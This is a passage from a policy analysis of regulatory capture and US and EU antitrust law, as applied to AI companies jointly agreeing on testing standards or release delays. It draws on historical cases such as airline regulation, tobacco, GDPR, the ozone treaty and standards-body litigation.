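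Philip Morris had about half of the cigarette market in both 2009 and 2019. The law might have protected it from a decline, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the law. The market did become more concentrated when Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015.

The serious challenge came from e-cigarettes, which the FDA did not bring under the law until 2016, after new companies had entered freely. In 2018 Philip Morris's parent, Altria, paid $12.8 billion for about a third of the e-cigarette maker Juul, and later wrote off almost all of the investment.

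Once the clearance rule applied to e-cigarettes, it excluded small firms. In 2021 the FDA turned down applications for nearly a million flavoured products, mostly from small companies. By the summer of 2024, every e-cigarette it had authorised belonged to a large tobacco company. Shops across the country were still selling unauthorised disposables, many of them from China. Something similar could happen with AI if a release rule bound small American developers while users could still download foreign models.

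The public probably gained something. The share of American adults who smoke cigarettes fell from 20.6% in 2009 to 11.5% in 2021, but smoking was already declining, and taxes, local smoking bans and e-cigarettes all contributed.

### Privacy law: exclusion without capture

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. The largest American platforms lobbied hard to weaken the draft, so GDPR is a useful test of whether a rule can favour big companies that did not want it.

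For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside vendors supplied advertising, visitor statistics and other services to more than 27,000 popular websites before and after the law took effect. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of vendors by 15%. They were more likely to drop small vendors, and the vendor market became 17% more concentrated.

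The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of the vendors' market shares. If three vendors appear on 60, 30 and 10 websites, the index is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. If those counts drop to 57, 24 and 4, total use falls by 15% but the index rises by about 16%, to 0.53. The largest vendor's share grows even though it loses customers, because the other two lose a larger proportion of theirs.

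In the real data, the increase came mainly from vendors that used personal data, and Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. One likely reason is that a website could be liable for what its vendors did with visitors' data, which made a large company with many lawyers seem safer. By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels, but concentration remained higher among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

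Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found a larger effect on mobile apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by half. Most of the apps that left had few users. The drop in new apps matters more, because nobody can predict which ones will become popular. The economists' model implies that, in the long run, the law reduces the value users get from apps by about a third.

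That estimate does not count the value of better privacy. It also relies heavily on comparing the same store before and after the law, with no similar unaffected market as a control. If Google removed poor apps for other reasons at about the same time, the comparison would count some of those exits as effects of the GDPR.

Google benefited from the GDPR even though it did not write the law. A rule can hurt small firms without being corrupt, so legislators should check for this effect even when they trust everyone involved.

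### DuPont and the ozone treaty

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, resisted regulation for more than a decade, but in September 1986 it supported international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which originally required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

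DuPont stood to gain from a ban on CFCs. CFCs were cheap to make and earned the company little, while the substitutes were harder to make and would sell for several times as much. Few customers would pay that price while CFCs were still available, so DuPont needed a ban to create a market for the substitutes. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that this opportunity shaped the company's strategy.

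The timing fits other explanations too. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and DuPont announced its complete phase-out days after a scientific panel reported that ozone was also declining over populated areas. The company had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of regulation faded, and it had none ready for large-scale sale when it changed sides. It may have concluded that limits were coming and that a predictable treaty would be better than differing national bans.

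The treaty worked, whatever DuPont's motives were. Governments tightened it repeatedly, and production of almost all the substances it originally covered has stopped. According to a UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. One family of substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

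The treaty also left room for competitors because it restricted chemicals rather than companies, and several of DuPont's rivals developed their own substitutes. Developing countries got an extra ten years and a fund to help pay for the change. Independent scientists had measured the danger, so governments did not have to rely on DuPont's account of it.

### Intent, effect and public benefit

Three questions have separate answers in the seven cases: whether incumbents sought the rule, whether it kept competitors out, and whether the public was better off.

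| Case | Did incumbents seek the rule? | Did it shut out competitors? | Did the public benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Yes | Yes, from the main routes for 40 years | Unlikely; fares were much higher than on unregulated routes |
| Credit ratings | Not shown | Partly, in a market that was already concentrated | Doubtful |
| European car dealing | They wanted legal certainty and weakened the draft | Independent resellers, yes; rival carmakers, unproven | Less than the law required |
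| Cotton dust | No, their association sued | Disputed | Yes |
| Tobacco | The market leader did | Not clearly in cigarettes; small e-cigarette makers later | Probably |
| GDPR | No, the large platforms resisted it | Small web vendors briefly; many apps | More privacy, which the studies did not value |
| Ozone treaty | DuPont did, after long resistance | Not clearly | Yes, greatly |

A company's support for a rule does not reliably predict whether the rule will help it against competitors. Philip Morris got the law it wanted but gained little of the cigarette market, while the GDPR helped Google against smaller vendors for a time even though Google had opposed it. A rule that shuts out competitors may still benefit the public, since a rule that closes old mills may also protect workers from lung disease. As with self-regulation, we cannot tell from famous cases how often incumbents succeed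 in shutting out competitors.

These cases suggest checking whether applicants can learn a release rule's requirements in advance. The CAB and the SEC both controlled entry through case-by-case decisions, and an applicant could not know beforehand what would be enough. The ozone treaty set limits that any company could read and plan for. SAFA's founders could still publish objective criteria and give rejected applicants an independent appeal.

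An expiry date also helps. The car exemption lasted ten years at first and then seven, and each time the Commission had to decide whether to renew it. That gave consumer groups a regular chance to challenge it, and in 2002 the industry lost. The CAB's powers had no expiry date, and Congress took 40 years to remove them.

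## May competing companies lawfully agree on release limits?

Under US antitrust law, competing AI companies can usually agree on how to test their models, but agreeing on when to release them carries serious legal risk, even if the purpose is safety. A company acting alone can still delay its own model for as long as it likes.

### Agreements that restrain trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover almost any business contract, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, are illegal "per se", meaning that companies cannot defend them as reasonable.

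Agreements between competitors to limit output are normally illegal per se, because scarcity raises prices just as price-fixing does. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause has this form, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. By contrast, a common test method limits nobody's output if each company decides for itself what to do with the results, and it may help competition by letting customers compare models.

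Felstead applies these rules to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause their own similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides alone whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
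- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failure still stops another company's product.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement to pause, a court may find it illegal per se.

The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

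Losing an antitrust case is expensive because private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. If an illegal agreement to delay a release cost customers $200 million, they could claim $600 million, and any one of the companies might have to pay all of it.

### Safety as a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had chosen competition, so engineers who thought it too dangerous for their profession had to ask Congress for an exception.

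AI companies similarly argue that competition forces them to move too fast. Their case is stronger in one respect, because a release standard could apply only to models that had failed a test, whereas the engineers suppressed price competition on every project. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward pauses that follow a failed evaluation, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the market.

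But under the rule of reason, courts count benefits to competition, which do not include protecting third parties from a virus. The companies would have a better chance if they could show that a testing standard made customers trust AI models more and buy more of them.

### Companies that misused standards bodies

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a widely adopted safety code for boilers. In the early 1970s, McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A newcomer, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive, who was also vice-chairman of the society's boiler subcommittee, helped draft a letter asking whether such a delay met the code. The subcommittee's chairman had helped plan the inquiry, and his reply implied that the product was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then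 used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although its leaders had not approved the scheme and the society had gained nothing from it. The volunteers had used the society's authority, and the Court wanted to give standards bodies a reason to watch for such abuse. SAFA would face the same liability if a member's employee used SAFA's name to discredit a competitor's model.

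*Allied Tube* (1988) concerned a 1980 vote by the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes an electrical code that many governments adopt as law. The proposal was to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Makers of competing steel conduit spent more than $100,000 recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

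The steel companies had followed the association's rules and raised a genuine safety question, because burning plastic can give off toxic fumes. The Supreme Court still held that they could be liable. It accepted that private standards can benefit the public, but only if the process prevents companies with a stake in the outcome from biasing it. If three developers of closed models voted on whether open-weight models could meet SAFA's standard, a court would have good reason to examine the vote closely.

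### The carmakers' smog programme

American carmakers began cooperating on pollution controls in the 1950s and agreed to share their patents. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation to delay the technology. According to the complaint, they had agreed that none of them would install a new device before the others were ready.

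Events in California supported the charge. In 1964 the carmakers told the state they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California then approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which made controls compulsory for the 1966 models. Within months the carmakers announced they would have their own devices ready in time.

The companies settled in October 1969 without a trial or an admission of guilt, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement, a consent decree, barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about the technology.

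A joint AI safety programme could have the same effect if members agreed that nobody would adopt an expensive safeguard before the rest. To avoid this, SAFA could make its standards a minimum and leave members free to compete by exceeding them.

### Lobbying and government supervision

Companies may jointly ask the government for a rule that they could not lawfully impose themselves. The leading case, *Noerr* (1961), came from the same conflict between railways and truckers that Stigler studied. The railways ran a publicity campaign against trucks, partly through groups that appeared independent, and persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier loads. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the Sherman Act, even if the railways' only aim was to destroy their competitors. The Court reasoned that people have a right to petition the government and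 that any restraint of trade comes from an official decision.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore campaign together for a law against releasing powerful open-weight models, but they would risk antitrust liability if they agreed among themselves to keep such models off the market. This makes antitrust law a much better defence against a private cartel than against regulatory capture.

An industry body can also gain antitrust immunity by acting for a government. Dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board, which sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists who offered cheaper teeth whitening to stop. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a state board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them,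 and not compete in that market.

That ruling covers bodies that act for a state. For bodies under federal supervision, courts ask whether Congress meant the supervision to replace antitrust law. The New York Stock Exchange once had its members cut off a Texas dealer's wire connections without a hearing. In 1963 the Supreme Court let antitrust law apply because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975 it found the exchange's fixed commissions immune from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC power over them and the SEC was using it.

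Google's FARO might therefore gain protection if Congress created it and an agency reviewed its rules. SAFA would have no such protection if it started without government oversight. The White House told the three companies to agree on standards, but that would not protect them either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that informal encouragement from federal officials did not excuse oil companies that had conspired to raise petrol prices.

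### Four possible SAFA rules

Courts have not ruled on a release standard for AI, so the ranking in this table is an inference from the older cases.

| Hypothetical rule | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SAFA publishes common tests for help with biological weapons, and each company decides how to respond to its results | Low | Nobody gives up a product or a release date |
| Each member gives outside testers its model 30 days before release, without telling other members the date | Moderate | The rule delays launches, but only for testing, and members still race to finish first |
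| SAFA certifies only models that can be withdrawn, and members refuse to host any others | High | Competitors jointly shut out open-weight models |
| When one member's model fails a test, all members stop work on similar models | Very high | Competitors jointly limit output |

SAFA could make the third rule legally safer by dropping the refusal to host and certifying any model that passed its tests, whether or not the developer published the weights. The fourth rule would be legally safer if SAFA only announced the danger and let each company decide how to respond, but then a company that feared falling behind its competitors might carry on.

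SAFA's other planned functions, such as accrediting auditors and setting rules for incident reports, would usually carry little risk if SAFA applied the same criteria to everyone and kept prices and product plans out of its discussions.

### The companies' requests

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. On 23 February 2026, they opened a public inquiry into whether to write new ones. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, urged the agencies to protect joint research, safety testing and technical standards for AI. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC who favours light regulation, would not protect "naked" agreements on output, meaning those that serve no wider joint project.

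Anthropic had already asked for clearer rules on safety cooperation. In September Amodei went further and called for an exemption that would let competitors slow down together. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He does not oppose all guidance on cooperation, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

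AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's charge of "moat-digging" reflects the same suspicion as the "cartel" accusation in Cohere's essay.

### The Banks-Schiff bill

Congress already had a narrower proposal, a bill that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July with sponsors from both parties in the House. Banks's office, in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presented it as a defence against Chinese espionage, including distillation. But the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would also protect agreements to hold back American models.

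The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could share information and assistance on certain AI security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI to reduce those risks, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. The listed risks include theft by hostile countries, help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself dangerously.

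To limit abuse, a company that claimed the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose played at most an insubstantial part. A plaintiff could use Amodei's remark that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage to argue that a delay failed this test. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop even a sincere agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

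The part on joint delays has weaker safeguards than the part on sharing information:

- The companies would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval, and they could begin as soon as they had sent the notice.
- The notices would be secret, so a competitor might not learn of an agreement that harmed it.
- The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and no expiry date for the exemption.
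- Its explicit statement that the exemption does not permit price-fixing or boycotts refers only to information sharing.

An agreement to fix prices would fail the purpose test anyway, but a boycott might not. The text does not limit companies to holding back their own models, so cloud companies might agree not to host a competitor's open-weight model. They might argue that publishing the weights had reduced the developer's ability to shut the model down, which resembles one of the listed risks, but they would still have to prove that safety was their purpose. Congress could close this gap by limiting joint delays to the participants' own models and extending the ban on boycotts to such delays.

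The bill has had no activity since its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). Supporters have also tried to attach similar language to other legislation. In June Representative Bob Latta offered an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* that would have protected exchanges of information used to coordinate delays. The July bill goes further by naming the agreements themselves. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. If the Banks-Schiff bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

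### Does legal doubt prevent useful cooperation?

The best evidence that antitrust concerns deter companies from cooperating involves distillation. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", because of antitrust concerns. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes this testimony and adds that employees of leading developers often give the same explanation in private. Its authors helped develop the bill through the Law Reform Institute, and Meserole speaks for an industry group. Still, his claim is specific, and companies have little other obvious reason to avoid discussing a practice that costs them money.

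Just Security also explains why companies might need to restrict releases together. If one developer limits a new model to trusted partners to prevent distillation, a Chinese company can distill another developer's comparable model. A joint restriction would prevent this, but it is also the security measure that looks most like a cartel, because it would deprive ordinary customers of every comparable new model at once.

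Antitrust law has not prevented all cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, although only models already on sale. Commercial rivalry also discourages companies from sharing information, so removing the legal risk might achieve less than the bill's supporters hope.

Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, reject the companies' request altogether as "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Many antitrust specialists also oppose an exemption, though not always because they distrust the companies. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of unnamed experts whether agreements to slow AI needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive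 standards. Another cited the *Professional Engineers* case and objected to letting the agencies trade competition against other social goals. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel itself, so the answers are not a representative survey.

The case for an antitrust exemption is stronger for sharing information about attacks and distillation than for agreeing to delay releases. Sharing a list of suspicious accounts does little harm to customers, while a joint delay keeps products from them. Congress made the same distinction in 2015, when it exempted the sharing of information about cyberattacks but not agreements to withhold products.

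### Alternatives to an exemption

Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a planned agreement and say whether it would sue. These reviews often take months, and a favourable answer does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. But the department can move faster. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it and the FTC promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. An AI company that blames antitrust law for blocking a particular safety agreement could test that claim at little expense by submitting the agreement for review.

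The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research, also offers some protection. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) explains that the act guarantees qualifying projects a rule-of-reason analysis and can limit damages to the actual loss. In the earlier example, customers could then claim $200 million instead of $600 million. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary, reviewable limits in response to specific dangers. A related law protects standards organisations, but not the companies that take part in them. It requires the organisations to be open, balance different interests and allow appeals, so SAFA might not qualify if its three founders kept control.

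The government could also lead the talks. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets federal officials sponsor agreements between competitors to meet a threat to national defence. An official chairs the meetings, the government keeps a transcript, and the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the agreed plan have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. For AI, Section 708 would offer more public control than the Banks-Schiff bill, which requires only a secret notice, but that control would depend on officials being willing to refuse the companies' requests.

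The simplest legal solution is a statute that sets when every developer must stop. Felstead points out that companies obeying a binding law are not conspiring. Amodei proposes this in his November outline, asking Congress to set the waiting period between models. Such a law would remove most of the antitrust problem, but it would give the companies a strong reason to influence how Congress wrote it.

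### European law

Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. An agreement can be exempt if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. The Commission generally accepts technical standards if anyone affected can take part, the process is transparent and companies remain free not to comply. It is stricter about agreements that hold technology back. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission accepted cooperation on some technical questions, but not an agreement to withhold a better product. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. These rules would apply to SAFA's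 members if a joint delay affected customers in Europe, even if they had made the agreement in the United States.
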